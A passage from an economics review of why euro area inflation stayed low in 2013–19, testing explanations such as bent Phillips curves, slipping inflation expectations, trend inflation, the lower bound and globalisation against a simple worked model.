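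The direct evidence for a change in slope is weak. Bobeica and Sokol found some increase in the slope when they split their sample and when they let the coefficients vary over time, but their estimates were very uncertain. Koester and colleagues, using data to the end of 2019, found no meaningful change around the low-inflation years. They also repeated the American VAR exercise for the euro area, comparing the effects of a bond premium shock before and after the financial crisis. The ranges of plausible responses were wide and largely overlapped, for both output and prices.

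An estimate of a single fixed slope could still be too low if the ECB's own actions had obscured the link between slack and inflation. Fabian Eser and co-authors checked this in 2020 by applying McLeay and Tenreyro's method to the euro area. Koester and colleagues report that Eser's team found the Phillips curve was not flat but still couldn't fully explain the low inflation of 2013–19.

### Curves that bend

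All of these estimates assume a straight line, so that moving the output gap from −4 to −3 has the same effect on inflation as moving it from 0 to +1. Many economists doubt this, mainly because employers rarely cut pay. In a deep slump, wages stay frozen instead of falling, so extra unemployment reduces inflation only a little further. When the economy is close to full capacity, firms raise prices because they can't quickly produce more. On this view, the curve is flat in a deep slump and steep near full capacity.

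Low inflation should make the bend sharper. If normal pay rises are 5%, an employer can lower real wages by giving 2%, but if they are 1%, even a small reduction requires a pay cut. Firms also have less reason to change their prices often when other prices hardly move. *Low Inflation Bends the Phillips Curve* (Gagnon and Collins, 2019) made this case for the United States. Gagnon and Collins then tested it on many countries with Kristin Forbes. They found that when inflation was below 3%, the curve was flat while output was below potential and steep once output rose above it. At higher inflation, the curve was straight and fairly steep.

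Goulet Coulombe (2019), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, reached a similar result without choosing the shape of the curve in advance. He used a machine-learning method that searches a large set of economic data for the conditions under which a coefficient changes. In US data, the effect of unemployment on inflation has weakened since the 1980s and is extremely weak after every recession. Slack lowers inflation only a little, although a tight labour market can raise it.

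A curve of this shape is a good explanation for the missing disinflation of 2009–11. *Resolving the Missing Deflation Puzzle* (Harding, Lindé and Trabandt, 2022) builds a structural model in which firms are reluctant to let their prices move far from their competitors'. In the full model, a very large shock lowers inflation much less than a series of small ones would suggest, so the model reproduces the mild fall in inflation after 2008. When its curves are replaced with straight-line approximations, as economists commonly do, the model no longer explains that mild fall.

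The same curve makes the later puzzle worse, because the recovery moves the economy from the flat part to the steep part. With a slope of 0.05 when the gap is negative and 0.2 when it is positive, the worked model forecasts inflation of 1.35% for 2014 and 2.04% for 2018, and its forecasts are too high in every year. American estimates have the same problem. Hooper's team cite one by Doser, Nunes and Sheremirov, in which the slope is about zero when unemployment is more than two points above its natural rate and about −0.6 otherwise. By that estimate, inflation should rise by about 1.5 points, other things equal, when unemployment falls from two points above the natural rate to half a point below it.

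Those who think the Phillips curve is bent can argue that it steepens at a lower unemployment rate than forecasters assumed. Yutaka Harada, then on the Bank of Japan's policy board, argued in 2018 that Japanese inflation responds more once unemployment falls below 3%, so unemployment had to fall further to raise inflation. He may be right about Japan, but that would mean there was more slack than the official figures showed.

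A Phillips curve that bends in the opposite direction would fit 2017–19 better. Firms might cut prices in a slump to keep customers, then hesitate to raise them in a recovery for fear of losing those customers. But such firms should have cut prices sharply after 2008, when inflation fell surprisingly little.

Tests on euro area data don't consistently support any one of these shapes. Bobeica and Sokol added the square of slack to their equations to allow for a curve. The extra term was significant in some versions, but mostly not once they included import prices. A separate slope for positive output gaps mattered in only a fraction of the equations. The models that did best had a curve that is steeper when slack is very large or very small and flatter in between. Such a curve could slow the rise in inflation as the economy approaches normal, but like the others, it predicts inflation at the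 expected rate when the output gap is zero.

### Pay restraint left over from the slump

Reluctance to cut pay can also hold inflation down after a recession ends. Suppose an employer would have cut pay by 3% in the recession but froze it instead. Its workers now earn about 3% more than the going rate. When the going rate starts rising by 2% a year, the employer can give 1% raises for three years until its pay matches the going rate again. Pay growth stays low while unemployment falls, then returns to normal.

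Mary Daly and Bart Hobijn of the San Francisco Fed called this "pent-up wage deflation". It would explain both halves of the twin puzzle, since inflation that fell too little in the slump would then rise too little afterwards. Bobeica and Sokol consider it a possible explanation for the early part of the euro area recovery.

However, this restraint should fade as pay comes back into line, and that timing fits wages better than prices. The shortfall in euro area wage growth shrank in 2017 and 2018, as expected if employers had worked off most of the excess pay, but price equations became less accurate in those years. When the worked model starts each year from actual inflation, its overprediction grows from 0.05 percentage points in 2015 to 0.65 in 2018. Pent-up restraint would instead make the overprediction largest early in the recovery and smaller each year.

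## Checking inflation expectations and the trend

In every version of the worked model so far, inflation moves toward about 1.9% as the output gap closes, because the model assumes that people expect 1.9%. But firms and workers may have stopped expecting inflation of nearly 2%, in which case forecasters were predicting a return to the wrong rate.

### Two meanings of anchoring

Economists use well-anchored expectations to explain why inflation fell so little after 2008, and poorly anchored expectations to explain why it rose so little after 2012. The two claims need separate evidence.

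Ball and Mazumder's first equation forecast deep deflation for 2010 because it set expected inflation equal to recent inflation. In later work, they assumed that people expect inflation to be at the Federal Reserve's target, whatever it has been recently. With this assumption, and with slack measured by short-term unemployment, they could explain why inflation fell so little. In 2013, the International Monetary Fund gave a similar explanation for twelve advanced economies.

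López-Pérez (2015), in *Do Professional Forecasters Behave as if They Believed in the New Keynesian Phillips Curve*, tested the Fund's explanation on individual answers to the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters. After the crisis began, respondents' inflation forecasts reacted less to their unemployment forecasts, as the Fund's account implies. But he found no support in the survey for better-anchored expectations as the reason, and he suspected that employers' reluctance to cut pay mattered more.

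Even if the Fund was right about the slump, firm anchoring makes the recovery harder to explain. The table shows the worked model's forecasts under three assumptions about expected inflation, with each forecast building on the one before:

| Expected inflation | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.9% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 1.94 |
| Slips to 1.7% in 2014 and stays there | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 1.39 | 1.74 |
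| Equals the previous year's inflation | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Actual (rounded) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Forecasts that assume anchored expectations are good for the slump but poor for the recovery. If expectations have no anchor, the forecasts are far too low throughout. Assuming that expectations slipped modestly improves the 2018 forecast by 0.2 points, but that forecast is still 0.74 points too high.

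People might also base their inflation expectations on their outlook for the economy. Passamani, Sardone and Tamborini (2021), in *Inflation puzzles, the Phillips Curve and output expectations*, assume that people forecast inflation with a Phillips curve of their own. With the worked model's coefficients, their equation becomes:

inflation = 1.9 + 0.4 × (0.5 × expected output gap + 0.5 × actual output gap)

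A gap of −1 lowers inflation by 0.4 points if people fully foresee it, but by only 0.2 points if they expect a gap of zero. In a slump, a loss of anchoring therefore looks like a steeper Phillips curve, which is another possible explanation for the evidence of steepening in 2013–14. In a recovery, people who underestimate the economy's strength keep inflation down for a while.

Passamani and her co-authors conclude from euro area data for 1999–2019 that this mechanism can explain both the excessive disinflation and the missing inflation. The direction is plausible, since ECB staff also underpredicted growth in those years. The size is harder to believe, because people would have to expect a gap of −4.5 for inflation to be 1.0% when the actual gap is zero. In the equation, inflation also returns to 1.9% as soon as people stop being surprised.

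### The level of long-run surveys

To check whether inflation expectations fell, economists look at forecasts of inflation about five years ahead. By then the effects of an oil price fall or a recession should have faded, so the forecast should equal the inflation rate people think the central bank will deliver.

Respondents to the ECB's survey give a single figure for inflation and probabilities for different ranges of it. Koester and colleagues report that the average single figure was close to 2% before the financial crisis. From early 2019 it was slightly below 1.7%, the bottom of the range that respondents took to be the ECB's aim. Statistical tests place the shift in the average in the first quarter of 2019.

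The average implied by the probabilities fell much earlier, in the third quarter of 2013, near the start of the low-inflation period. A forecaster can keep the same central figure while giving low outcomes more probability. Suppose a respondent puts a 70% chance on inflation of 1.9% and 15% each on 1.4% and 2.4%, which averages 1.9%. If the chances of 1.4% and 2.4% change to 25% and 5%, the most likely outcome is still 1.9%, but the average falls to 1.8%.

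The two measures of expected inflation slipped more than five years apart. The single figures moved too late to explain the low inflation of 2017 and 2018. The probabilities moved at about the right time, but only slightly. In the worked model, lowering expected inflation by 0.2 points lowers a forecast made from the previous year's actual inflation by only 0.1 points, which reduces the 2018 error from 0.65 to 0.55.

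Long-run expectations had also tracked slow-moving averages of actual inflation fairly closely until 2015. The averages then kept falling, but survey expectations did not start to follow until 2019. Professional forecasters seem to have trusted the ECB for several years after its record worsened. If wage bargainers and shopkeepers noticed sooner, these surveys would not have captured the change in their expectations.

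### Market prices and the risk premium

Financial markets provide a daily measure of inflation expectations. In an inflation swap, one party pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever inflation turns out to be. The fixed rate investors accept for a year starting four years from now is a guide to the inflation they expect in that year.

By this measure expectations collapsed. Koester and colleagues report that the rate peaked at 2.7% shortly before the financial crisis and was 0.7% in March 2020, when the pandemic began. But a swap is also insurance, and its price includes a premium for risk:

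swap rate = expected inflation + inflation risk premium

When investors mainly fear high inflation, they pay a fixed rate above the inflation they expect, so the premium is positive. When they mainly fear very low inflation, the premium can turn negative. If the swap rate is 1.2% and the premium is −0.5 percentage points, investors expect 1.7% inflation, but a reader who treated the swap rate as expected inflation would think expectations had collapsed.

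Correcting for the premium makes the fall in swap rates much smaller and brings them close to the surveys. The corrected rate, like the survey average, fell from near 2% to a little below 1.7% by 2019. The correction is an estimate from a statistical model of swap rates at different maturities, and market strains can distort those rates. The premium is also informative, because investors who pay to insure against very low inflation evidently see it as a serious risk.

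### Whether long-run expectations follow short-run news

An average of 1.9% doesn't prove that expectations are anchored, since it could be there by coincidence. A stricter test asks whether long-run expectations move when news arrives that should matter only in the short run. The usual regression is:

daily change in long-run swap rate = *α* + *β* × surprise in the data release + residual

The surprise is the difference between a published figure and what analysts had predicted. If expectations are anchored, *β* is about zero, because one month's inflation figure does not help predict inflation five to ten years ahead. Koester and colleagues estimated *β* over a moving three-year window, using first releases of inflation, output and business survey data for the euro area and its four largest economies.

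Swap rates for the five years starting five years ahead became somewhat more responsive to surprises after 2013, but the effect is tiny. Even the largest estimates are less than a hundredth of a percentage point for a surprise of typical size. It would take many surprises in the same direction to lower expectations noticeably.

The related evidence is mixed. Short-run swap rates affected long-run ones throughout the low-inflation period, but this could reflect risk premiums moving together at all horizons. In the survey, short-run expectations affected long-run ones only during the financial crisis and around the start of the ECB's large asset purchases. In some models, long-run survey forecasts reacted to lower-than-expected inflation but not to higher-than-expected inflation.

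The test can also miss an earlier fall in expectations. Once long-run expectations have fallen from 1.9% to 1.6%, they may settle there and stop reacting to news. The regression would then show firm anchoring despite the fall. Economists therefore need to check both the level of expectations and their response to news.

### Households and oil prices

Professional forecasters and swap traders don't set wages or shop prices, but economists use their forecasts, mainly because the data on them are better and because some evidence suggests that firms and trade unions consult professional forecasts when forming their own.

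The choice of expectations measure matters for the missing disinflation, the earlier half of the puzzle. Passamani and colleagues summarise a 2015 study of the United States by Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, who replaced professional forecasts with households' expectations in a Phillips curve. Oil and other commodity prices rose strongly after the recession, and households responded by expecting higher inflation, while professionals did not. With household expectations in the equation, the missing disinflation disappeared.

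If households watch petrol prices that closely, cheaper oil from 2014 should have lowered their expectations and then inflation. This would fit 2015 and 2016, but it fits 2018 less well, because by then energy prices were rising faster than ECB staff had forecast, which should have raised households' expectations again.

Household surveys are hard to use as a substitute because people report rates that are too high. Koester and colleagues attribute much of this to unsure respondents who round up. American firms also report rates that are too high, but by less, according to Econbrowser's *One Year Ahead CPI Inflation Expectations* (2021). From April 2018, when the survey of firms began, the average error in one-year forecasts was about 0.6 percentage points for households, 0.4 for firms and 0.2 for professionals, although none of these differed significantly from zero in so short a sample.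 Changes in household answers are still informative, but their level can't simply replace the 1.9% in the worked model.

### New Zealand's backward-looking price setters

New Zealand's central bank aims for inflation of 1% to 3%, with a focus on 2%. Inflation fell below 1% at the end of 2014 and stayed there for nearly two years, although the economy was growing strongly. Karagedikli and McDermott (2018), in *Inflation expectations and low inflation in New Zealand*, attribute much of this to a change in how people form expectations. They model expected inflation as a blend:

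expected inflation = *θ* × recent inflation + (1 − *θ*) × survey forecast

When they estimated a Phillips curve with this blend, the weight *θ* on recent inflation had risen substantially since 2008–09. A temporary fall in import prices could then hold inflation down for longer, because it lowered the inflation people expected and therefore domestic prices and wages.

With *θ* at one half, the worked model's expected inflation for 2017 is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 1.45%, which lowers its inflation forecast for that year from 1.45% to 1.23%. The 2018 forecast falls from 1.65% to 1.43%. But the 2014 forecast, which was already slightly too low, also falls, from 0.90% to 0.70%. Backward-looking expectations also only delay the return to 1.9%, because the survey forecast still pulls inflation up a little every year.

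*It's all in your head* (2016), a blog post on an earlier version of the research, objects to blending survey forecasts with recent inflation. People have already taken recent inflation into account when they give a forecast, so it makes little sense to add it a second time. In the worked model, putting half the weight of expectations on last year's inflation is the same as raising the coefficient on past inflation from 0.5 to 0.75. The regression can show that past inflation has more influence on current inflation, but not that beliefs are the reason, because pay agreements that compensate workers for last year's price rises would have the same effect.

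Another question in the blog post is why people would have started to look back at past inflation. They may have lost confidence in the central bank, but surveys only partly support this. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2016) said in March of that year that expectations had fallen significantly across a range of measures. A few months earlier, Croaking Cassandra's *weak inflation expectations again* (2015) had pointed out that five-year-ahead expectations were at their lowest since that survey question began in 2008. Yet McDermott (2016), then the bank's chief economist, said in his speech *Understanding low inflation in New Zealand* that only short-run expectations had fallen and that longer-run ones were still close to 2%. Five-year-ahead expectations could still have been near the target at their record low, because the series was short.

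New Zealand's experience also shows that expectations can become more backward-looking even when interest rates are above the effective lower bound. The Reserve Bank was still planning further rate cuts when McDermott spoke.

### Japan, where the anchor was near zero

The Bank of Japan reviewed its policy in September 2016, after more than three years of trying to raise inflation to 2%. Stanford APARC's *Stanford economist evaluates Japan's monetary policy assessment* reports that the bank attributed missing the target to cheaper oil and to inflation expectations, which had risen when the easing began, then flattened, then weakened.

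Haruhiko Kuroda, the bank's governor, explained the reasoning a few weeks later in the Brookings Institution's *A Conversation with Governor Haruhiko Kuroda, Bank of Japan* (2016). He said that Japanese expectations were still largely adaptive, meaning that people based them on recent inflation. The fall in oil prices from the summer of 2014 therefore lowered expectations as well as current inflation. The bank's survey of firms fits this account. In autumn 2015, according to ForexLive, firms expected inflation of 1.5% in five years, down from 1.6% in the previous survey, and 1.2% in one year, down from 1.4%.

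Kuroda thought it "a little naïve" to believe that a central bank could raise expectations just by announcing a higher target. The Bank of Japan instead promised to keep expanding the money supply until inflation had exceeded 2% and remained stably above it. If people base their expectations only on the inflation they have seen, the bank has to raise inflation before expectations will rise.

By contrast, Shintani and Soma (2020) estimated that professional forecasters' long-run inflation expectations, which had been below zero, rose significantly after the easing of April 2013. Long-run expectations also became less tied to short-run ones, a change the two economists describe as re-anchoring.

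Households were harder to convince. Watanabe (2026), in *Japan's Missing Inflation Anchor*, examined the full distribution of their answers to a government survey instead of the average. In April 2012 many people expected prices to rise by 2% to 3%, but a large group expected no change. He measured how much larger the share answering exactly zero was than the neighbouring answers would suggest. This excess fell sharply in spring 2013 and then rose again, though not to its earlier level. It became very small only after spring 2022, when firms began widely passing on higher costs.

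In Kuroda's account, expectations follow recent inflation, so any sustained rise in inflation will lift them. In Watanabe's, many people's expectations are anchored at zero, so they will discount a modest rise as temporary, and prices will barely respond to easing. Watanabe's account better explains why three years of positive underlying inflation hadn't raised expectations enough by 2016. It also means that a country with firmly anchored expectations can still miss its inflation target for years if they are anchored at the wrong rate.

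### Estimating trend inflation

Economists can avoid choosing whose expectations matter by estimating the trend from inflation itself. They use a Phillips curve in which the level that inflation returns to can move:

inflation − trend inflation = effect of slack + temporary shocks

The model lets the trend change a little each quarter. If inflation is lower than slack implies for one or two quarters, the model treats the shortfall as a temporary shock. If the shortfall continues, the model gradually lowers the trend.

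Koester and colleagues combined three such models with equal weights: the Jarociński-Lenza model of hidden slack, a Phillips curve whose coefficients change over time, and a model that also uses a production function. The estimated trend of headline inflation fell from 1.8% in the second quarter of 2013 to 1.6% at the end of 2019, while that of underlying inflation fell from 1.6% to 1.3%.

The estimates are uncertain enough that the trend may not have fallen. The strongest evidence for a decline is that the whole range of plausible values moved down. The probability that the trend was below 1.5% rose from 10% in mid-2013 to 37% at the end of 2019. Koester and colleagues don't say which index these figures describe, but it is almost certainly headline inflation, because an underlying trend with a central estimate of 1.3% would be more likely than not to be below 1.5%.

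Some of the uncertainty arises because estimates of the trend are always least precise for the last few quarters. Economists need later data to judge whether low inflation in 2019 was temporary or lasting, and the pandemic disturbed the data that would normally have shown which it was.

The result also depends on whether the trend is assumed to be anchored. It is stable in versions that tie it to a fixed number or to survey expectations, but declines from 2011 in versions that leave it free. The trend in the GDP deflator, which covers the prices of everything produced in the euro area, was steadier than the trend in consumer prices. If price setters across the economy had come to expect lower inflation, the deflator's trend should have fallen as well.

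Other models find larger falls. Barigozzi and colleagues' estimate, described earlier, fell from 2% to about 1% by 2016. Hasenzagl, Pellegrino, Reichlin and Ricco equate trend inflation with long-run expectations and date its decline to early 2014. In a 2019 VoxEU article, they suggest that the ECB may have eased too late in 2012–14 and find a higher trend in the United States, where professionals' five-year forecasts were also higher. They add that a larger output gap combined with a flatter Phillips curve would have given the same inflation forecast.

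The ECB's trend estimates go a long way towards removing the bias in the worked model. Suppose expected inflation is 1.6% in 2014 and falls evenly to 1.3% by 2018, and each forecast starts from the previous year's actual inflation:

| Year | Expected inflation | Forecast | Forecast error | Error with expected inflation at 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.60% | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| 2015 | 1.53% | 0.86 | +0.14 | −0.05 |
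| 2016 | 1.45% | 1.03 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| 2017 | 1.38% | 1.19 | −0.19 | −0.45 |
| 2018 | 1.30% | 1.35 | −0.35 | −0.65 |

The average error shrinks from −0.26 to −0.04, but the errors still drift downwards, from an underprediction in 2014 to a sizeable overprediction in 2018. So a falling trend alone doesn't reproduce flat inflation.

Half of the correction in 2018 arises because the underlying trend was already 1.6% at the start, 0.3 points below the 1.9% in the model. The other 0.3 points come from the decline in expectations after 2013, and this part is very uncertain.

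### The effective lower bound and the 2013 simulation

A central bank would normally offset a 0.4-point fall in expected inflation by cutting its interest rate by at least as much. At the effective lower bound it can't, so real borrowing costs rise, demand weakens, and inflation falls further.

The bound can also lower inflation expectations. Koester and colleagues suggest that people may conclude that the central bank lacks the tools to raise inflation, or that it minds low inflation less than high inflation. The fall in trend inflation roughly coincided with a fall in the natural rate of interest, the real rate that keeps the economy at its potential. A low natural rate leaves the central bank less room to cut interest rates before reaching the bound.

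But the bound alone can't have caused the forecast errors. ECB staff took the path of interest rates from financial markets, so their forecasts already assumed that rates would stay very low. The bound contributed to the errors only by making unexpected shocks more damaging.

ECB economists tested the size of this effect with the New Area-Wide Model, starting from the staff projection of December 2013. They made two changes:

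- They raised potential output by 0.1% in each of the five quarters before the projection began, which left the output gap 0.5 points lower than staff had assumed.
- They lowered the inflation objective that people attribute to the ECB by 0.1 points in each of the four quarters before it began, while the ECB's true objective stayed the same. Long-run expectations therefore fell by 0.4 points.

Together the changes lowered inflation by a cumulative 0.2 points or so over the projection. With interest rates stuck at the lower bound, the effect was about a third larger, roughly 0.27 points. Extra potential output raised GDP, while lower expectations reduced it by raising real borrowing costs. At the bound, the two effects roughly cancelled out. The combination could therefore lead forecasters to overpredict inflation without making a large mistake about growth.

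The simulated effect on inflation is small compared with the forecast errors. Staff overpredicted inflation excluding energy by a little over 0.4 percentage points a year on average, or more than 0.8 points over two years. The simulation accounts for a quarter to a third of that. It also assumes that expectations had fallen by 0.4 points before 2014, but the surveys didn't show a fall of about that size until 2019.

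The worked model responds much more strongly to the same two changes, which lower its forecast by 0.30 points in 2014 and 0.45 in 2015, or 0.75 points in total. This is probably because firms in the ECB's model act on new expectations slowly, whereas in the worked model half of any change reaches prices within a year. Nobody knows the right speed with much confidence, so the simulation is better evidence that slipping expectations and hidden slack can reinforce each other than of how much they contributed.

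The ECB could still influence inflation expectations when interest rates were at their lower bound. Koester and colleagues report that unexpected policy easing significantly raised short- and medium-term inflation swap rates after the ECB began buying government bonds on a large scale in 2015, but not before. The Bank of Japan, however, concluded in its December 2024 review of past easing that its measures had moved expectations to some degree but not enough to anchor inflation at 2%, according to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024).

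### Rudd's objection

All of this assumes that expected inflation affects actual inflation. Rudd (2021), a Federal Reserve economist, reviewed the theory and evidence in *Why Do We Think That Inflation Expectations Matter for Inflation?* and concluded that this assumption rests on "extremely shaky foundations". He particularly disputed the claim that expectations determine inflation's long-run trend. Bank Director (2021) quotes him as saying that central bank economists who present this claim as settled give policymakers an "illusion of control".

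The euro area surveys give his argument some support. If expectations drove the trend, they should have fallen first, but professionals' point forecasts fell years after inflation did, which suggests that they were following it. A strong correlation between long-run expectations and average inflation is therefore weak evidence that expectations drive the trend.

Marginal Revolution's *Do inflation expectations matter for inflation?* (2021) replies that Rudd overlooked relevant research. It cites a survey by Coibion and co-authors, who found that expectations affect what households and firms do, although it is unclear how, especially for firms. Econbrowser accepts many of Rudd's arguments but maintains that expectations matter and that the question is how much.

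The replies don't show that a one-point fall in long-run expectations eventually lowers inflation by one point, as the worked model assumes. They can show only that households act on their expectations, for example by buying a car sooner because they expect higher prices. Larger changes in expectations provide stronger evidence. Hazell and colleagues traced the American disinflation of the early 1980s mostly to lower long-run expectations. In the euro area, those expectations fell by only about 0.3 points, so the effect is hard to separate from everything else that lowered inflation between 2013 and 2019.

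## Checking influences from abroad and firms' pricing

Expected inflation fell too little to explain the low inflation of 2017–19 by itself, and the wage data suggest there was little hidden slack in those years. Economists have therefore also looked at foreign competition and at how firms set prices. To explain the whole shortfall in the worked model, such influences would have to lower inflation by 0.25 percentage points in 2016, 0.45 in 2017 and 0.65 in 2018.

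### Why a steady drag causes no new errors

Globalisation is a popular explanation for low inflation because it gives consumers cheaper imports and makes domestic firms and workers compete with foreign ones. But it would make previously accurate forecasts too high only if its effect on inflation grew. Suppose cheap imports had lowered inflation by 0.2 percentage points every year since the 1990s. A Phillips curve estimated on those years would have a constant 0.2 points lower than otherwise, so its forecasts would already allow for cheap imports. If the drag then grew to 0.3 points, the next year's forecast would miss only the extra 0.1. With half of each year's inflation carrying over, as in the worked model, the extra drag would eventually lower inflation by 0.2 points.

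Globalisation had already slowed by 2012, whereas it would have had to speed up afterwards to explain the missing inflation. Koester and colleagues describe rapid integration from the early 1990s until the financial crisis and a stall afterwards. International supply chains grew more slowly, banks gave less support to trade, and emerging economies, which trade less relative to their size, made up more of the world economy. The timing also fits poorly in earlier decades. Inflation in advanced economies fell steeply in the 1980s, before integration took off, and many central banks adopted inflation targets in the early 1990s, when integration was speeding up.

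The idea that globalisation eroded firms' pricing power also predates the puzzle. The BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks) suggested it, in the introduction to a volume of research on inflation, as a reason why inflation in the 1990s had stayed well below model forecasts. Bobeica and Sokol's data start in 1995, so their equations already reflect much of that downward pressure on inflation.

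Globalisation was an old drag on inflation, but it could still have had a new effect if the effective lower bound stopped the ECB from offsetting it, as Koester and colleagues suggest. They estimated Phillips curves for 30 countries and found that trade integration weakened the link between slack and inflation mainly where interest rates were already low. But a weaker link only flattens the curve, which can't keep inflation at 1% once the output gap has closed. The lower bound may have made globalisation matter more, but this evidence doesn't show that globalisation lowered inflation in 2017–19.

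### Import prices and inflation abroad

Most Phillips curves already include a measure of foreign prices. Each of the ECB's equations includes either import prices or the price of oil in euros, but they still left large shortfalls in inflation unexplained from late 2017. Globalisation could explain these shortfalls only if it affected inflation through something other than these prices.

Cheaper imports also lower overall inflation less than they seem to, because they mainly lower the price of goods relative to services. Attinasi and Balatti, cited by Koester and colleagues, found that the persistent component of inflation in advanced economies was slightly lower where globalisation was further advanced. The effect came through goods prices, and services prices partly offset it. Most of the fall in euro area underlying inflation after 2012 came from services, so cheaper imports are unlikely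 to explain most of it.

Inflation rates move together across countries. Ciccarelli and Mojon showed in 2010 that a single global factor accounted for about 70% of the variation in headline inflation across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. But inflation can be similar across countries because they all face the same oil price or because their central banks adopted similar targets. When Koester and colleagues extracted such a factor from 33 economies, it explained some of the movement in euro area headline inflation after 2012 but not in underlying inflation.

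In 2019, Kristin Forbes made the broadest case for foreign influences, using data on many countries. She found that commodity prices, exchange rates, slack abroad and competition among producers all affected consumer price inflation, and that their role had grown over the previous decade. They mattered much less for core inflation and wages. Her results support adding more foreign variables to models of headline inflation, but they are less help in explaining why ECB staff kept overpredicting core inflation.

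Koester and colleagues tested globalisation by adding measures of it to their large set of Phillips curves. Some came from the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, which scores countries on how much they actually trade, invest and communicate across borders, and separately on how far their laws allow it. Others measured participation in international supply chains. With the measures of actual exchange, globalisation contributed slightly less to inflation than it did on average, but the effect was far too small to remove the errors. The legal measures gave a larger effect in 2013–14, but only because one indicator of financial openness jumped briefly in some countries. Neither set of measures explains the errors in 2017–19.

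### Slack abroad and supply chains

Foreign slack might lower inflation even if import prices don't change. If a factory's owner could move production to a country with many unemployed workers, the employees may accept smaller pay rises to prevent the move. The factory may also keep its prices down to avoid losing customers who could buy abroad. Import statistics would miss this pressure if the factory never moved and its customers never switched. Borio and Filardo argued in 2007 that Phillips curves should include slack in the rest of the world for this reason. In 2017, Auer, Borio and Filardo found that the growth of international supply chains was an important channel through which foreign slack affects domestic inflation.

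Other studies have given mixed results, and Koester and colleagues report little support for adding global slack to Phillips curves for the euro area. Even if global slack did matter, it would have to be large to explain the errors. If the worked model had an extra term equal to 0.1 times the output gap abroad, foreign slack would be half as powerful as domestic slack. For that term alone to explain the errors, the foreign gap would have to be −4.5 in 2017 and −6.5 in 2018. The rest of the world would have needed a deeper slump than the euro area had in 2014, and one that was getting worse.

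Supply chains might also change how strongly prices respond to slack at home. Koester and colleagues estimated a Phillips curve for the 19 euro area countries together, using data for 1999–2019, and let the slope vary with a country's involvement in trade and supply chains. Inflation responded less to domestic unemployment in the more integrated countries. This helps explain why prices in a small, open economy respond less to its own business cycle than prices in a large one. But it is weak evidence that the euro area curve changed after 2012, because integration varied about 2.4 times as much between countries as over time within a country.

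### A VAR with 23 variables

Bobeica and Jarociński conclude instead that economists had paid too much attention to foreign influences. Their VAR contains the consumer price level, eight measures of domestic activity such as GDP and unemployment, six domestic financial variables including interest rates, and eight global variables, including world GDP, the oil price and US consumer prices. Every equation includes several past values of all 23 variables, and the data cover so few years that an ordinary regression would fit chance movements. They therefore used a Bayesian prior, which keeps the coefficients close to a simple starting assumption unless there is clear evidence against it in the data.

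They then made conditional forecasts, which take the later path of some variables as known. The method relies on past correlations between forecast errors in different variables. Suppose that in past data, when GDP came in 1% below forecast, prices came in 0.2% below forecast on average. If actual GDP is 1% lower than the model predicted, the method lowers the price forecast by 0.2% and then calculates the effects on later quarters.

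For the missing disinflation, Bobeica and Jarociński estimated the model on data up to early 2008. Its inflation forecast was poor when they gave it the actual path of domestic activity, but matched actual inflation almost exactly when they gave it the global variables instead. In the published version of the paper, they attribute this to strong spillovers from US inflation. For the missing inflation of 2012–14, by contrast, the forecast was poor with the global variables and accurate with domestic activity.

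A conditional forecast doesn't show causes, because a world recession also lowers euro area GDP. Bobeica and Jarociński therefore used a smaller VAR, with seven variables, to separate domestic shocks from global ones. They did this in two ways:

- They assumed that domestic shocks affect global variables only after a delay. This is a common method, but the choice of delay is somewhat arbitrary.
- They assumed that a domestic shock changes domestic output by more than global output. For example, a shock that lowers euro area GDP by 1% and world GDP by 0.3% would count as domestic, while one that lowers them by 0.5% and 0.8% would count as global.

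In both methods, global shocks were important most of the time, but domestic shocks were relatively more important during the missing inflation period. This makes sense because the sovereign debt crisis was a European event. Economists who had concluded from 2008 that inflation was mostly global were likely to miss the larger role of domestic shocks.

### What hindsight can prove

The conditional forecasts are a fair test of the model's account of inflation. Bobeica and Jarociński gave the model the later path of activity but not of inflation, so it would probably have failed if it had fitted earlier price movements only by chance. Its success suggests that the link between activity and prices still held in 2014.

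But the exercise ends in 2014, so it covers the easier part of the puzzle. The worked model and Bobeica and Sokol's single equations also do well while slack is large, so the exercise does little to distinguish good models from poor ones.

Knowing the true path of output in advance would not have corrected the ECB's inflation forecasts in later years either. Staff had underpredicted growth, so they would have forecast even higher inflation.

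Other studies give different estimates of how much domestic and foreign shocks contributed to low inflation. Ciccarelli and co-authors (2017) found that domestic shocks caused the first stage of low inflation and global shocks dominated afterwards. That fits the large foreign contribution to the ECB's forecast errors in 2017–19. Pinilla-Torremocha (2026), in *Persistent and transitory inflation in the euro area*, argues that such VARs measure inflation's movements around a fixed path, so a lasting fall can only appear as a series of temporary ones.

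Pinilla-Torremocha's model lets each type of shock change both trend inflation and the temporary deviations from it. It also uses firms' labour costs and households' answers about prices to estimate the trend. Weak demand at home and abroad lowered trend headline inflation from 2% to 1% between late 2012 and early 2016. If expected inflation in the worked model is 1.0% from 2016 on, and each forecast starts from the previous year's actual inflation, the forecast errors for 2016, 2017 and 2018 are +0.20, zero and −0.20.

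That removes most of the bias, but Pinilla-Torremocha estimated the trend using data up to 2024, which forecasters did not have at the time. The estimated fall in the trend is also much larger than the 0.2 to 0.3 points that ECB staff found with their models. If the estimate is right, foreign weakness mattered because it helped to lower the trend, and adding it to a forecast as a separate drag would count the same effect twice.

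### Wages and goods prices in the United States

Firms might also have stopped passing higher costs on to their customers. Pass-through is the share of a rise in costs, such as wages, that firms pass on through higher prices. A fall in pass-through could explain why falling unemployment and rising wages had little effect on inflation.

Heise, Karahan and Şahin (2020), in *The Missing Inflation Puzzle*, trace this to American goods prices. Prices of goods other than food and energy rose by about 20% as unemployment fell from its peak after the 1981–82 recession, but barely rose in the expansion that began in 2009. Services prices behaved much as they had in earlier recoveries. They calculated that core inflation would have weakened only about half as much since the 1980s if goods prices had risen as they did then. Slow wage growth doesn't explain the weak rise in goods prices, because wages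 rose at similar rates in goods and services. Once unemployment was back at its earlier low, labour costs per unit of output even rose faster in manufacturing than in the whole economy.

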